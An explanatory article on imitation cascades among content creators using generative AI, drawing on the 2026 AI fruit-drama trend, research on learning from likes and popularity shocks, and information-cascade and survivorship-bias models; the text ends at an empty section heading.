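# Imitation cascades among content producers who use generative AI

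## What an imitation cascade is and how one forms

An imitation cascade is a process in which each visible success attracts more producers to the same format, whose copies attract still more. A format is the part of a work that others can reuse, such as a plot, a character type, a visual style or a way of writing titles. Publishers and television companies have long copied each other's hits. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video from a written request, has made copying faster, so a producer can see in the morning what drew an audience and post a version of it by the afternoon. When many people do this at once, a platform may fill with versions of a few formats.

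The AI-generated fruit dramas of 2026 can be traced by date. On 28 February the TikTok account @trombonechef posted a video about a strawberry woman who has an affair with her boss, an eggplant. She gives birth to an eggplant, and her strawberry husband understands what happened. According to *Cheating AI Fruit*, an entry in the online meme encyclopedia Know Your Meme, the video gathered 2.9 million views in two weeks. Part two followed on 1 March and gathered 24 million over the same span. Also on 1 March, another account, @brhealt, posted a video of a blueberry woman cheating with a banana. A day later it posted one of a blueberry woman with a zucchini lover and a zucchini baby, which passed 1.2 million views. On 8 March a third account posted a video in which a raspberry betrays a blueberry with a lemon she met at a club. Know Your Meme still lists the entry as unconfirmed, but Complex's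 *Cheating AI Fruit Videos Are the Latest Trend Taking Over the Internet* and Daily Dot's *AI slop videos of cheating fruit are taking over TikTok* both name the same first account and put its biggest video at over 26 million views.

The craze grew much larger when an account named Ai Cinema, which opened on 13 March, put the fruit into a parody of the television dating show *Love Island*. The account had 3.1 million followers after nine days, according to a count that the Daily Dot reproduced. AFP reported in The Star's *AI-generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm* (2026) that the most popular episode had drawn 39 million views, and The Express Tribune (2026) put the whole series at nearly 300 million. Accounts with counterfeit episodes followed, as did spin-offs such as *Candy Love Island* (The Queen's Journal, *‘Fruit Love Island’ trend marks rise in AI-generated social media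 content*), *The Summer I Turned Fruity* and *Fruit Paternity Court* (both in Lorenz's podcast notes, *AI Fruit Slop Is The New Greek Mythology w/ Kyle Chayka*).

Ai Cinema's series lasted less than three weeks. Its maker announced the end on 28 March, citing harassment and lost revenue, according to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union; AFP dates the finale to 1 April. The copying went on without it. On 29 June the top three places on TikTok's short-drama chart went to AI series about an adulterous mango, a pregnant male seahorse out for revenge and a pregnant cockroach whose partner betrays her, as a Chinese technology site reported in 钛媒体's *水果AI、海马孕夫、蟑螂人......猎奇AI剧，为何霸榜海外？*

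### The loop

Engagement is the record of how an audience reacts, measured in views, watch time, likes, comments and shares. On TikTok, much of it is shown publicly beside the video, so rivals can see what worked. The counts don't show why people watched, and a view counts the same whether the viewer admired the video or scorned it. Ludmila Lupinacci, who lectures in digital media at the University of Leeds, told AFP that the glitches in the fruit clips might be part of their appeal, even where they invite mockery and "hate-watching".

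The first copier may not have acted on such numbers. Know Your Meme's figures are two-week totals, and @brhealt posted its first fruit affair one day after the original, when the totals may have been far lower. Perhaps both accounts already worked in a related format. @trombonechef tagged its videos "talkingfood" and used a soundtrack credited to "HealthyTipsForU", and @brhealt's soundtrack is named "Brainrot Health". Other accounts had been posting videos of AI food shouting storage and cooking advice at the viewer since August 2025, and Know Your Meme's *AI Food Yelling At You* records one from 30 December with 14 million views in a month. A producer already making talking-food videos would need little prompting to add a romance plot. Ai Cinema is a clearer example of a producer following a visible success, since the strawberry's numbers had been public for nearly two weeks by 13 March.

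Making a copy takes little invention. In *雷人短剧披上水果外衣卷土重来* (2026), a Beijing Evening News (北京晚报) article on the format's arrival in China, a creator with more than 100,000 followers described taking a plot that had already succeeded in live-action short dramas, changing the fruit names and a few details, and leaving the rest to AI tools. The reporter watched over a hundred of the resulting videos and found revenge stories in more than 70 percent, whereas the early TikTok clips were about adultery and paternity. Chinese creators had kept the characters but given them local plots.

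Producers often take formats apart like this and recombine the pieces. Picsart, which sells image-editing software, called the fruit show "a template anyone can use" in a tutorial and suggested vegetables in office dramas. By August, *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) had documented cartoon carrots that kill potatoes in the style of drug cartels and Islamic State propaganda.

Whether a copy finds an audience depends on the ranking system, the software that selects which works a platform shows to whom, largely from predicted engagement. Zou and Xu (2026), in *After One-Click Video*, describe the usual procedure with round numbers. The platform shows a new video to about a hundred people who may be interested. If it does better than the average of similar videos, the platform shows it to about five hundred people, then to larger and larger groups until it falls short. An unknown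 account can reach a large audience this way, which helps to explain how Ai Cinema reached millions within days of opening. The procedure probably also helps copies at the start, because people who have just watched one fruit drama are an obvious test audience for the next.

Piera Riccio, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, encountered this as a viewer. After she took an interest in a series about a pregnant strawberry, Instagram began showing her more and more videos like it. In *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry*, Riccio (2026) annotated all 137 that appeared between mid-March and late April. They came from 61 accounts and were in seven languages or had no speech. Forty-three showed a pregnancy, and in 28 of those the baby's appearance revealed an affair. Because Instagram had picked these videos for someone who was already interested in them, they may well overstate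 how alike the whole genre was, but they fairly represent what an interested viewer saw.

Each copy that passes the test becomes a public success with its own counters, and the next producer can copy it in turn. Some of the output also ends up in the data used to train later models, because developers gather much of that data from the public internet.

### Variety and quality

As producers move to a winning format they stop making something else. Homogenization is a fall in the variety of works across a population, whatever happens to the quality of each. To measure it, researchers usually pass each work, or a text that describes it, through a model that turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. Works with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The semantic similarity of two works is the cosine of the angle between their vectors *a* and *b*:

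$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides out the lengths of the vectors, so only their directions affect the score. Two vectors that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

Suppose a small platform carries three works, and viewers rate each out of ten. One of them, a fruit drama, does well, and the other two producers switch to making fruit dramas. This example uses vectors with three entries, though real ones have hundreds or thousands.

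| Producer | Before | Vector | Rating | After | Vector | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fruit drama | (3, 4, 0) | 8 | The same fruit drama | (3, 4, 0) | 8 |
| B | Travel diary | (0, 3, 4) | 5 | Fruit drama on a cruise ship | (3, 6, 2) | 7 |
| C | Ghost story | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | Fruit drama in a haunted villa | (2, 2, 1) | 6 |

Before the switch, the products for every pair add up to 12 and every vector has length 5, so each similarity is 12/25, or 0.48. Afterwards, the three similarities are 33/35, 14/15 and 20/21, which average 0.94. The average rating has gone up from 6 to 7, so a viewer who picks a video at random can expect a better one, but there are no travel diaries left for viewers who wanted one.

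The score depends on the model and its input. A score computed from captions won't reflect a shared soundtrack, and if the only change to a story is that a blueberry becomes a raspberry, one model may classify it as a new story while another may not.

The popular name for this kind of material, AI slop, mostly refers to its quality. "Slop" meant waste and animal feed for centuries, and in the 2010s users of anonymous forums such as 4chan applied it to films they thought lazy and interchangeable. Definitions of AI slop differ. Cambridge Dictionary added a sense in June 2025 that covers very low-quality internet content, especially from AI, while Pugnana stresses mass production with minimal human input. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) studied 516 Reddit posts and comments that use the term. They define slop as AI content that has defects of substance or origin, that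 platform incentives sustain, and whose worth audiences dispute. They coded 305 items as dealing with defects in the content, such as fused limbs and nonsensical plots, and 43 as dealing with cluttered and repetitive feeds. People who complain of slop mostly mean that something is badly made or morally ugly. A single botched video doesn't homogenize a platform, but a cascade of videos would, even if they were all polished.

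### Four sources of likeness

A high similarity score does not show that anyone copied anyone. Four processes can produce it, and from outside they look much the same.

Copying rivals is what drives a cascade. The best evidence of copying is arbitrary detail shared by unconnected accounts. For example, a baby of the wrong vegetable recurs in their videos about adultery, though such a story doesn't require it. Riccio also found that videos from different producers almost always had the same melancholy music.

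Producers also repeat their own hits. @trombonechef had reached the twelfth part of the strawberry saga by mid-March. Ai Cinema let viewers vote on the plot through an online form, as The Decoder reported, which kept the series close to what they had last liked. Because one account can post many similar videos, counting videos instead of accounts overstates the number of producers involved.

A news event can push many people towards the same subject in the same week without any of them looking at the others' work. In January 2025 an Instagram account called FutureRiderUS was posting AI clips of a motorcycle in futuristic landscapes, which got 20,000 to 30,000 views each. When fires broke out in Los Angeles, the account posted a burning Hollywood sign, which got a million views, and then firefighters rescuing baby animals, which got 23 million, according to 404 Media's *Inside the Economy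 of AI Spammers Getting Rich by Exploiting Disasters*. The fires explain the change of subject, but they less easily explain the choice of the Hollywood sign, since other fake images of it on fire were already going around. The baby animals look like the account's attempt to build on its own success.

Videos can also look alike because of the tools used to make them. The Leader's *Something juicy has entered the villa* (2026), a student newspaper article, relays a *New York* magazine account that traces the fruit trend to an AI program called Object Talk, which Lorenz also names as one of the tools in use. The attribution is uncertain because Ai Cinema had not disclosed what it used. Riccio argues more generally that the soft, rounded, cute look of the dramas comes partly from the models, which reproduce visual patterns in their training data. If so, two people who had never seen each other's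 work could produce very similar strawberry characters.

In a case from September 2026, the effect of a shared tool is hard to separate from the effect of imitation. After the language model Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, people began asking it to write programs that draw explainer videos frame by frame. Zou and Xu report that a week later an industry newsletter wrote that such videos had "taken over the timeline". The shared model may explain part of the resemblance. But tutorials and ready-made instruction packs also spread the method, and other leading models soon gave similar results, so people were plainly copying a technique. To separate the two influences, a researcher would need works from producers who used the same model but had not seen one another's output, and a scrape of a platform rarely provides these.

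Little of this began with generative AI. Zou and Xu describe Demand Media, a company that used algorithms to find search terms with high advertising prices and paid freelancers 15 to 20 dollars a piece to write for them. It produced more than 4,000 articles and videos a day. Google's 2011 "Panda" update, which targeted low-quality sites like these, affected about 11.8 percent of search queries in the United States. The fruit dramas also had closer precedents. Another article in The Express Tribune (2026) describes the AI cat videos of the year before, which already featured cheating scandals. Li and Banks describe one with 186.5 million views, about a poor ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white one. People will chase traffic with whatever tools they have, so the question is what changes when a copy takes hours instead of days and the people competing for the same viewers all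 use a handful of models.

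## How engagement leads creators to repeat themselves

Creators often copy their own hits, as @trombonechef did with the strawberry saga. Psychologists call the underlying process reinforcement, in which people repeat actions that bring rewards and drop those that don't. On a platform, the main reward is engagement, which sometimes brings money.

### Learning from likes

In the simplest model of reinforcement, a creator carries an estimate of how many likes each format will bring and corrects it after every post:

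$$\text{new estimate}=\text{old estimate}+\text{learning rate}\times\text{surprise}$$

The surprise is the number of likes the post received minus the number the creator expected. The learning rate ranges from 0, where she ignores the results, to 1, where she expects the next post to get as many likes as the last.

Suppose a creator makes ghost stories and fruit dramas, and posts of either kind usually get about 100 likes. She expects 100 from each, and her learning rate is 0.2. Her first post, a ghost story, gets slightly fewer than 100. Her second, a fruit drama, gets 1,100 because a celebrity happens to share it. She now expects more likes from fruit dramas than from ghost stories, so she makes another fruit drama.

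| Post | Format | Likes expected | Likes received | Surprise | New estimate for that format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghost story | 100 | 80 | −20 | 96 |
| 2 | Fruit drama | 100 | 1,100 | +1,000 | 300 |
| 3 | Fruit drama | 300 | 100 | −200 | 260 |

The third post did no better than usual, but her estimate for fruit dramas is still far above her estimate for ghost stories. If she always picks the format with the higher estimate, and every later fruit drama gets its usual 100 likes, that estimate will fall towards 100 but never reach the 96 she expects from ghost stories. She will then never make another ghost story, although her audience likes them just as much. Real results vary more than this, and people sometimes make things for fun, so she would probably go back to ghost stories eventually. But she learns nothing about a format while she isn't using it, so one lucky post in another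 format can keep her away from it for a long time.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (Lindström, Bellander and colleagues, 2021) fitted a reward learning model to more than a million posts by over 4,000 people on Instagram and on three sites about men's fashion, women's fashion and gardening. In the model, people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting, so they post sooner when likes have been plentiful. For about 70 percent of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. In a separate experiment with 176 people, the researchers varied the rate of likes and confirmed that it affected how soon people posted again.

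People differ in how strongly they respond to likes. In *Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback*, adolescents on Instagram had a higher learning rate than adults. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 Twitter users and got the best fit from a model that combined reward learning with habit, meaning a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace regardless of the response. The most frequent posters showed more signs of habit, which counts slightly against the idea that they are the users most driven by likes.

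Creators also post more after a hit, even a small one. Srinivasan (2023), in *Paying Attention*, used data on two billion Reddit posts and counted a post as viral if it reached the 80th percentile for upvotes, Reddit's version of likes. Over the next month, people with a viral post posted 183 percent more per day than the comparison group. On TikTok the increase was 190 percent. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes made a large difference and the next 200 added fairly little. Srinivasan also had bots add AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts. Three comments led people to post 15 percent more, but six had no effect on average, partly because other users reacted badly to them and more often accused the commenters of being bots.

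These findings concern when and how much people post. A creator could post twice as often after a hit and still change the subject every time, so showing that engagement leads to repetition requires evidence about what creators post.

### Awards given at random

Popular creators may differ from unpopular ones in talent or ambition, so it is hard to isolate the effect of popularity. *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?* (Burtch, He and colleagues, 2022) addressed this problem with an experiment that randomly assigned Reddit's Gold Award, a badge that users could give one another. Over two months, the researchers anonymously gave the award to posts by 905 users. The setting was a creative-writing community, according to C. T. Bauer College of Business' *How Do We Manage the Crowd?* (2021). The awards led recipients to post more often, write longer posts and produce new texts that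 were more similar to the one that had won the award.

The direction of these effects is more certain than their size. *Peer Recognition Increases User Content Generation but Reduces Content Novelty*, a 2019 conference draft by Burtch, He and colleagues, reports a 95.3 percent increase in length. *Peer Awards Increase User Content Generation but Reduce Content Novelty*, a February 2020 seminar abstract by Burtch, reports a 39.6 percent increase.

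Both drafts described the effects of awards as mixed, because recipients wrote more but their writing was less novel. The published paper is more positive about awards. They had their strongest effects on newcomers, whose work is generally more novel than established members' work, so the community can end up with more novel writing even while each recipient repeats herself.

That argument holds as long as the newcomers' first stories differ, because ten newcomers who each rewrite their own first story still give readers ten kinds of story. Variety across a platform can fall if creators converge on one another's formats, or if those with a popular format outproduce the rest. Srinivasan's figures make the second possibility plausible. If people with hits nearly triple their output for a month while others carry on as before, popular formats will take up more of the feed without anyone copying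 a rival.

*A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026), a later Reddit experiment, did not reproduce the rise in output. It studied 2,442 posts and comments between April 2025 and January 2026. The awards came with a short message from an account that looked like either a person or a bot. Recipients did not become more active, and those told by a bot that they had won a lottery wrote less than the control group. Reddit had rebuilt its award system since the first experiment, and a signed message may have felt more like an invitation to chat than an honour. The new study also split its sample among nine conditions, which made small effects hard to detect. It did not measure similarity to the awarded post, so it neither supports nor contradicts the earlier finding on repetition.

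*Novelty in Content Creation*, a paper in *Marketing Science*, describes an experiment on a digital art site in which recognition led artists to repeat themselves less. The researchers randomly varied the recognition that artists received and used image-recognition software to compare their pictures. Awarded artists then made work that was more novel relative to both the awarded picture and their own past work.

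The learning rule can fit both results because it doesn't specify what counts as repeating an action. An artist who wins an award for a strange picture may conclude that people want more pictures like it, or that they want something strange. Recognition may also make an artist confident enough to take a risk. These explanations are guesses, but the conflicting results are reason enough not to assume that praise automatically leads to repetition.

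### After a sudden hit

In *Effect of Popularity Shocks on User Behavior*, Gurjar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) looked for the first popularity shock in the histories of 30,969 users of an unnamed content-sharing platform. They defined a shock as a day when views were at least 50 times the user's running average and exceeded it by at least 1.5 million. They then converted the captions into vectors and compared captions from before and after the shock with captions from the day of the shock.

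Captions from the seven days before the hit had an average similarity of 0.625 to those of the hit, compared with 0.714 for captions from the seven days after. With 30-day windows, the scores were 0.656 and 0.699, so the gap was about half as wide. Creators may have drifted back towards their old material within the month, although averaging over more posts also changes the scores. They also posted more often just after the shock, and that increase faded too.

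Because the windows before and after the hit are equally long, a slow drift in someone's interests should affect both about equally. It is harder to rule out that a creator happened to begin a new series on the day of the hit, in which case her later posts would resemble the hit regardless of how many people had watched it. Captions are also an imperfect guide to videos, since someone who reuses the hashtags from a successful post will score as repetitive even if the footage is new.

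Views fell quickly after a hit. Within five days, views for half of the users had dropped below a tenth of the shock day's level and stayed there for three days in a row. Within 39 days, this had happened to 90 percent of users. Views lasted longer for creators who stayed close to the hit, but fell sooner for those whose consecutive posts closely resembled each other. Viewers seem to have wanted something similar to the hit but not the same post again, which is roughly what a serial with a new fruit in each episode offers.

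Scientists on Twitter reacted in a similar way. *The Impact of Viral Posts on Visibility and Behavior of Professionals* (Hasan, Cheyre and colleagues, 2022) followed 17,157 of them and identified those who went viral for the first time. Afterwards, these scientists tweeted more often and on fewer topics, and their tweets were more similar to the viral one than their earlier tweets had been. They also kept closer to their professional expertise, so repeating themselves partly meant talking more about their own field. They gained more followers than a matched control group in the short and long term. As on the content-sharing platform, going viral was not randomly assigned. A scientist who had just taken up a new subject might have gone viral because of it, and might have stayed with it even without the viral tweet.

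### Rewriting a series as it runs

Creators can see from view counts that something worked, and comments can suggest what it was. For *Audience in the Loop*, Cao, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 people, most of whom make micro-dramas, which are live-action serials with episodes of one to three minutes. Chinese fruit creators borrowed their plots from these serials. Some micro-drama teams film while they release episodes, so they can change a story based on how viewers respond.

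One screenwriter gave the series *Mr. Li, please sign for your twins, a boy and a girl* as an example of this. Viewers of the early episodes kept commenting that the second male lead was more handsome, so the team gave him more scenes and close-ups. By the fourth episode, likes had risen by 115 percent, comments by 70 percent and shares by 263 percent. This is one team's account of its own success, and there is no version of the series without the extra scenes for comparison. A serial that is catching on may gain likes with each episode whatever its makers do.

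Most companies shoot in batches and use the data for the next production, so revising a plot during release has not become standard practice. But feedback also influences other stages. Some teams publish test clips to see how viewers respond to a pairing of characters or a costume, and several of the interviewees preferred proven story templates to unfamiliar structures. One director said of departing from everyday emotional stories, "Whenever I film something else, traffic declines."

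The feedback can mislead creators. Teams sometimes buy traffic when a new episode starts slowly, which can inflate the view counts that others rely on. A small group of very active viewers writes a disproportionate share of the comments. Another director had stopped paying attention to comments because he could no longer tell real ones from AI-generated ones. Under the learning rule, these teams are correcting their estimates with rewards that may not have come from an audience. Several interviewees also described falling into formulas and burning out, and one screenwriter had left his company for that reason.

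### Creators who use AI

Most of the evidence on repetition predates the mass use of generative AI, which began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Burtch and colleagues had presented their Reddit results by 2019, the posts that Gurjar and colleagues analysed end in December 2021, and Hasan and colleagues published in May 2022. Oda and colleagues ran their experiment much later, but they studied bots that give awards, not creators who use AI. Some of the micro-drama makers did use AI. One director worked in an AI-assisted team of three to five people, which had begun to build its own AI tools for analysing traffic and audiences.

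Easier production could either increase or reduce repetition. In the model that Lindström and colleagues used, effort keeps people from posting in quick succession, so a tool that reduces effort should lead to faster posting and more rounds of learning. A creator could follow a lucky fruit drama with ten more in a day. But she could also find out within that day that the hit was a fluke, and trying another ghost story would take almost no effort.

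To find out which happens, researchers would need to reward AI-assisted works at random and see what their makers produce next. The closest data come from a study of Artbreeder, a site where people make pictures with AI and remix one another's. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analysed 130,882 images from the site and found that more novel images got more likes, by about 4 percent for each standard deviation of novelty. If users learn from likes, they should become slightly more original, but the study did not follow individual makers from one image to the next, so it can't show whether they did. Other users tended to build on less novel images, though the difference was only about 1 percent and the model explained little of the variation in remixing.

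## Why copying visible success can mislead a crowd

A creator who studies other people's posts can learn from far more results than her own posts provide. She can still draw the wrong lesson, and so can thousands of others looking at the same feed. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of one way this happens, which they called an information cascade, in which people rationally ignore their own information and follow earlier choices. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year. In the basic information cascade model, people see what others chose but never learn how it turned out, whereas creators in an imitation cascade copy visible successes.

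### How a crowd stops learning

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a review of the research, describes the simplest model of a cascade. People choose one after another between two options, one of which is better. Before choosing, each person receives a private signal, which is information nobody else sees, and it points to the better option with probability *p*. Each person also sees every earlier choice and reasons correctly about what those choices reveal.

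Suppose creators are choosing between fruit dramas and ghost stories. At the start, both are equally likely to be the better format, and each creator has a hunch that is right 60 percent of the time. Maya chooses first and has only her hunch, so she follows it. Omar goes next and can work out Maya's hunch from her choice. If his hunch agrees with hers, he picks the same format. If it disagrees, the two hunches cancel out and he tosses a coin.

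Suppose Maya and Omar both made fruit dramas, and Lin, who comes next, has a hunch in favour of ghost stories. Maya must have favoured fruit dramas. Omar probably did too, though he may have tossed a coin. When Lin weighs their choices against her own hunch, she puts the chance that fruit dramas are better at 53 percent, so she makes one. She would also have made one if her hunch had favoured fruit dramas, so Petra, who follows her, learns nothing from Lin's choice. Petra therefore faces the same decision as Lin, and so does everyone after her. Even if ghost stories are better, and most of these people have a hunch that they are, all of them will make fruit dramas.

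If Maya and Omar choose differently, their hunches must have been opposite, so Lin chooses as though she were first. The table gives the chances when ghost stories are the better format.

| Maya's and Omar's choices | Chance | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both make ghost stories | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Everyone makes ghost stories |
| Both make fruit dramas | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | Everyone makes fruit dramas |
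| One of each | 0.24 | Lin starts afresh |

The 0.8 is the chance that Omar follows Maya into ghost stories. He does so if his hunch agrees (0.6), or if it disagrees and the coin falls that way (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). The 0.7 comes from the same reasoning after Maya has made a fruit drama. A split only restarts the process, so the chance that the crowd ends up on the worse format is 0.28/(0.48 + 0.28), or about 37 percent. For any *p*, the chance that it ends up on the better one is

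$$\frac{p(p+1)}{2(1-p+p^2)}$$

Watching the crowd, however large it is, hardly improves on the 40 percent error rate of a creator who ignores everyone else. If creators published their hunches instead, a majority vote among 101 of them would be right about 98 percent of the time. But information soon stops accumulating, because creators begin to copy the crowd whatever their own hunches. There is a 76 percent chance that this has happened by the time Lin chooses, and a 94 percent chance two creators later.

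One well-informed person can make this worse. If everybody knows that Maya's hunch is slightly more reliable than their own, Omar follows her whatever he thinks, and the whole crowd depends on her hunch. When people can choose to wait, the timing can change too. In a model by Zhang that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, everyone else waits for the best-informed person to act and then follows immediately. A sudden rush into a format may therefore reflect one person's opinion.

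A wide choice usually prevents information cascades, because people adjust their choices slightly to fit what they know, and others can learn from the adjustments. Banerjee's model is an exception. It has a continuous range of options, but only one earns a return, and a near miss earns nothing. Some people have no information, and the rest have a tip that is either exactly right or worthless, without knowing which. People therefore do better to copy an earlier choice exactly, in case it was right. Creators are rarely in that position. They can replace a strawberry with a blueberry without ruining the video, and such changes may reveal something about what each creator believes. But adding options does not always help. In calculations by Bikhchandani and colleagues, going from three options to 49 did not improve the crowd's eventual choice when signals were right 51 percent of the time.

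### How easily the crowd can change its mind

The ten-thousandth fruit drama in this model rests on no more evidence than Lin's did. Suppose someone now publishes one more hunch, no more reliable than anyone else's, that ghost stories are better. A creator who privately agrees will put the chance that fruit dramas are better at 43 percent, down from 53, so she makes a ghost story. A creator with the opposite hunch still makes a fruit drama. Choices therefore reveal private information again, and the crowd may settle on either format. Bikhchandani and colleagues call an information cascade fragile when one extra signal of ordinary quality can break it.

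The possibility that the world has changed can also make a crowd switch. In one example, after a hundred choices there is a 10 percent chance that the better option is redrawn at random. Half of such draws leave the better option the same, so it changes only 5 percent of the time. The crowd switches just over 9 percent of the time, because doubt makes people rely on their own signals again. These figures assume signals that are right 90 percent of the time. With hunches as weak as Lin's, the crowd would keep its choice unless the chance of a redraw exceeded 24 percent.

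All this assumes that people realise how little the crowd knows. The review also covers models, by Eyster and Rabin and by Bohren, in which people treat earlier choices as more independent than they were. A creator who mistook ten fruit dramas in her feed for ten separate hunches would be 98 percent sure that the format was the better one, and every further copy would make her surer. A crowd that reasons like this becomes harder to persuade otherwise as it grows.

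### When everyone can see the results

Creators see each other's view counts as well as their formats, and this can keep them from copying a bad early choice. If Maya's and Omar's fruit dramas get few views, Lin has a good reason to try something else. But creators have no view counts for formats that nobody has tried.

Bikhchandani and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model by Cao, Han and Hirshleifer in which everyone sees all past choices and their payoffs. Option A yields either 1 or −1, and option B yields either 2 or −2. If someone tries A and gets 1, everyone then knows that A yields 1. A person would have to be more than 75 percent sure that B yields 2 to choose it over a certain 1. If nobody is that confident, nobody tries B, and the crowd never finds out whether it was better.

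A trial could still be worthwhile for the group. If B is equally likely to yield 2 or −2 points, the first person to try it gives up 1 point on average. Everyone after her gains half a point on average, because they can choose B if it works and A if it doesn't. In the model each person chooses once, so she gets none of that benefit. A creator who posts every day could make up for a failed experiment with later hits, which gives her more reason to explore. The strength of that incentive depends on how long she can use a new format before rivals copy it.

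More information about results doesn't always help, either. When payoffs depend partly on chance, a crowd can try both options several times and still settle permanently on the worse one. The review cites work by Le, Subramanian and Berry in which more precise online reviews can make a wrong cascade more likely, because people stop relying on their own information sooner. If each person must pay even a little for a private signal, only the first buys one, and the rest copy her. Finding out whether an audience would like ghost stories likewise takes more work than looking at a rival's view count.

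Seeing other people's results can nevertheless help a great deal. In *Payoff selectivity drives collective intelligence during dynamic resource tracking in humans*, Chirkov, Kurvers and colleagues (2026) had 621 people steer avatars through a virtual arena in search of a hidden, moving target, with more points for getting closer to its centre. Some people played alone and others in groups of five. In some groups, a coloured beam above each avatar showed how well that player was doing at that moment. Members of these groups scored about 5,200 points more than solitary players when the target was slow, and about 1,700 more when it was fast. Members of groups that could see one another's positions but not their results had no reliable advantage over solitary players with the slow target, and scored about 800 points less with the fast one.

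Audience taste also changes, so view counts may help creators abandon a format that has stopped working. But the beams were accurate and up to date, whereas view counts also reflect luck and the ranking system. The creators who most need to see a rival's failures may never come across them.

### The failures that nobody sees

Suppose creators have tried format A 10,000 times, with a hit rate of 1 percent, and format B 100 times, with a hit rate of 3 percent. Format A has produced 100 hits and format B three. A creator scrolling through popular videos sees about 33 hits in A for every one in B and will probably copy A, although a new video in B is three times as likely to succeed. To compare the formats properly, she would have to divide hits by attempts, but she can't see most of the 9,900 failures in A. Under the testing procedure that Zou and Xu describe, a video that does badly with its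 first hundred or so viewers isn't shown to more people.

If the next 1,000 creators divide themselves in proportion to the visible hits, 971 will choose A and 29 will choose B. Together they can expect between 10 and 11 hits. If they all chose B, they could expect 30, provided the added competition didn't lower its hit rate. The next group of creators will see about 28 hits in A for every one in B, which is almost as misleading.

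A full record of attempts would not immediately show whether B has a higher hit rate than A. B had three hits in only 100 attempts, and a format with A's hit rate would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time. Creators would have to try B more often to be sure, and the visible hits discourage them from doing so.

*Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (Denrell, 2003) describes this bias among companies. Many companies fail, managers can observe only the survivors, and books and the business press concentrate on the most successful of those. Risky practices look especially good in such a sample. Suppose a safe format always gets 1,000 views, while a risky one gets 10,000 views one time in twenty and 100 the rest of the time. The risky format averages only 595 views, but every video with more than 5,000 views uses it. Stanford Graduate School of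 Business (2004), in an article on Denrell's work, applied the point to careers, suggesting that managers who imitate the people at the top may be taking the same ill-advised risks as people who never got promoted.

Knowing about the bias may not be enough to correct for it. Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, asked people to bet on whether a college graduate or a college dropout was more likely to found a billion-dollar start-up. One group first saw five successful companies with founders who had graduated. Another saw the same five companies, each with a different founder who had dropped out. The researchers told both groups that there were plenty of examples of the other kind, and participants had to acknowledge this. Those who saw dropouts were still 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout than those who saw graduates.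 Most participants reported medium or high confidence, and many explained why their choice made sense, although the examples gave them no reason to think that education had caused the companies' success.

The participants had little else to go on, and only a dollar was at stake. Creators know about their own flops, and a rival's failed video often stays online with its view count, whereas a failed company may disappear. A creator could estimate a format's hit rate by looking through the accounts that use it and counting the failures, but she would have to search for those failures, while the hits appear in her feed.

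### Luck at the top

Even if every failure were on record, a creator would still have to judge how much of a hit's success came from its format and how much from luck, and this can be hardest for the biggest hits. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisational theorist James March in which many companies compete and each one's results vary around its own average. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the company with the most variable results, whatever its average. The day's top video on a platform with thousands of competing creators may likewise have come from someone whose approach was unlikely to succeed.

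The same reasoning applies to people who say they saw a craze coming. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), Denrell and Fang argued that correctly forecasting an extreme success can be a sign of poor judgement. Someone who regularly makes wild predictions will occasionally get one right, while a careful forecaster will rarely predict anything so unlikely. They found support for this in two laboratory experiments and in professional forecasts.

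In 2012 Denrell and Chengwei Liu published a model in which the most successful performers are on average less able than those just below them. This can happen when early luck leads to further success, a process known as cumulative advantage, and this effect is much stronger for some performers than for others. Extreme success is then mainly a sign that a performer was in a setting where the effect is strong. Liu's later analysis of 8,297 acts on the main American singles chart from 1980 to 2008 fits this model. After an act reached the top 20, its next single peaked on average between 40th and 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th did best on average with their next single.

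Top results aren't always this misleading. *A normative theory of luck* also reports a simulation in which 1,000 people choose in turn among ten items, weighing each item's quality against its share of earlier choices. In this simulation, early luck compounds equally strongly for every item. When people weighted popularity heavily, moderately successful items could be worse than less successful ones, but the most successful were still the best on average, because an item needed both quality and early luck to reach the top. Which model describes a platform better depends on how unevenly the platform spreads exposure. If some accounts get a much bigger boost than others from the same early success, their biggest hits are weaker evidence about the format they used.

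The order of someone's successes and failures can help separate quality from luck. *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders* (Denrell, Liu and Maslach, 2022) considers a case where an early success makes later success easy for everyone. After an initial success, good performers succeed again 70 percent of the time and weak ones 59.5 percent, so a second success is poor evidence of quality. After an initial failure, the rates are 50 and 20 percent, so a success is much stronger evidence. The paper also reports a similar pattern in data from Music Lab, an online experiment with song downloads. Among songs that ended with the same market share, those that were unpopular at first were better than those that started out popular.

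Someone deciding whether to copy Ai Cinema can learn more from its first episodes than from its later ones. The account was new when it posted the first episodes, so familiarity with it could not explain their views. Once it had millions of followers, an episode with a weaker idea could have done well too.

Copying successful creators can still be sensible. They may be luckier than everyone else but also better on average, in which case a newcomer who copies them will usually improve. Imprecise copying can also produce something new. Copying does the most harm when luck has been amplified so much that it outweighs differences in quality, and a creator can rarely tell from a view count whether that has happened.

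### How strictly "herding" applies to creators

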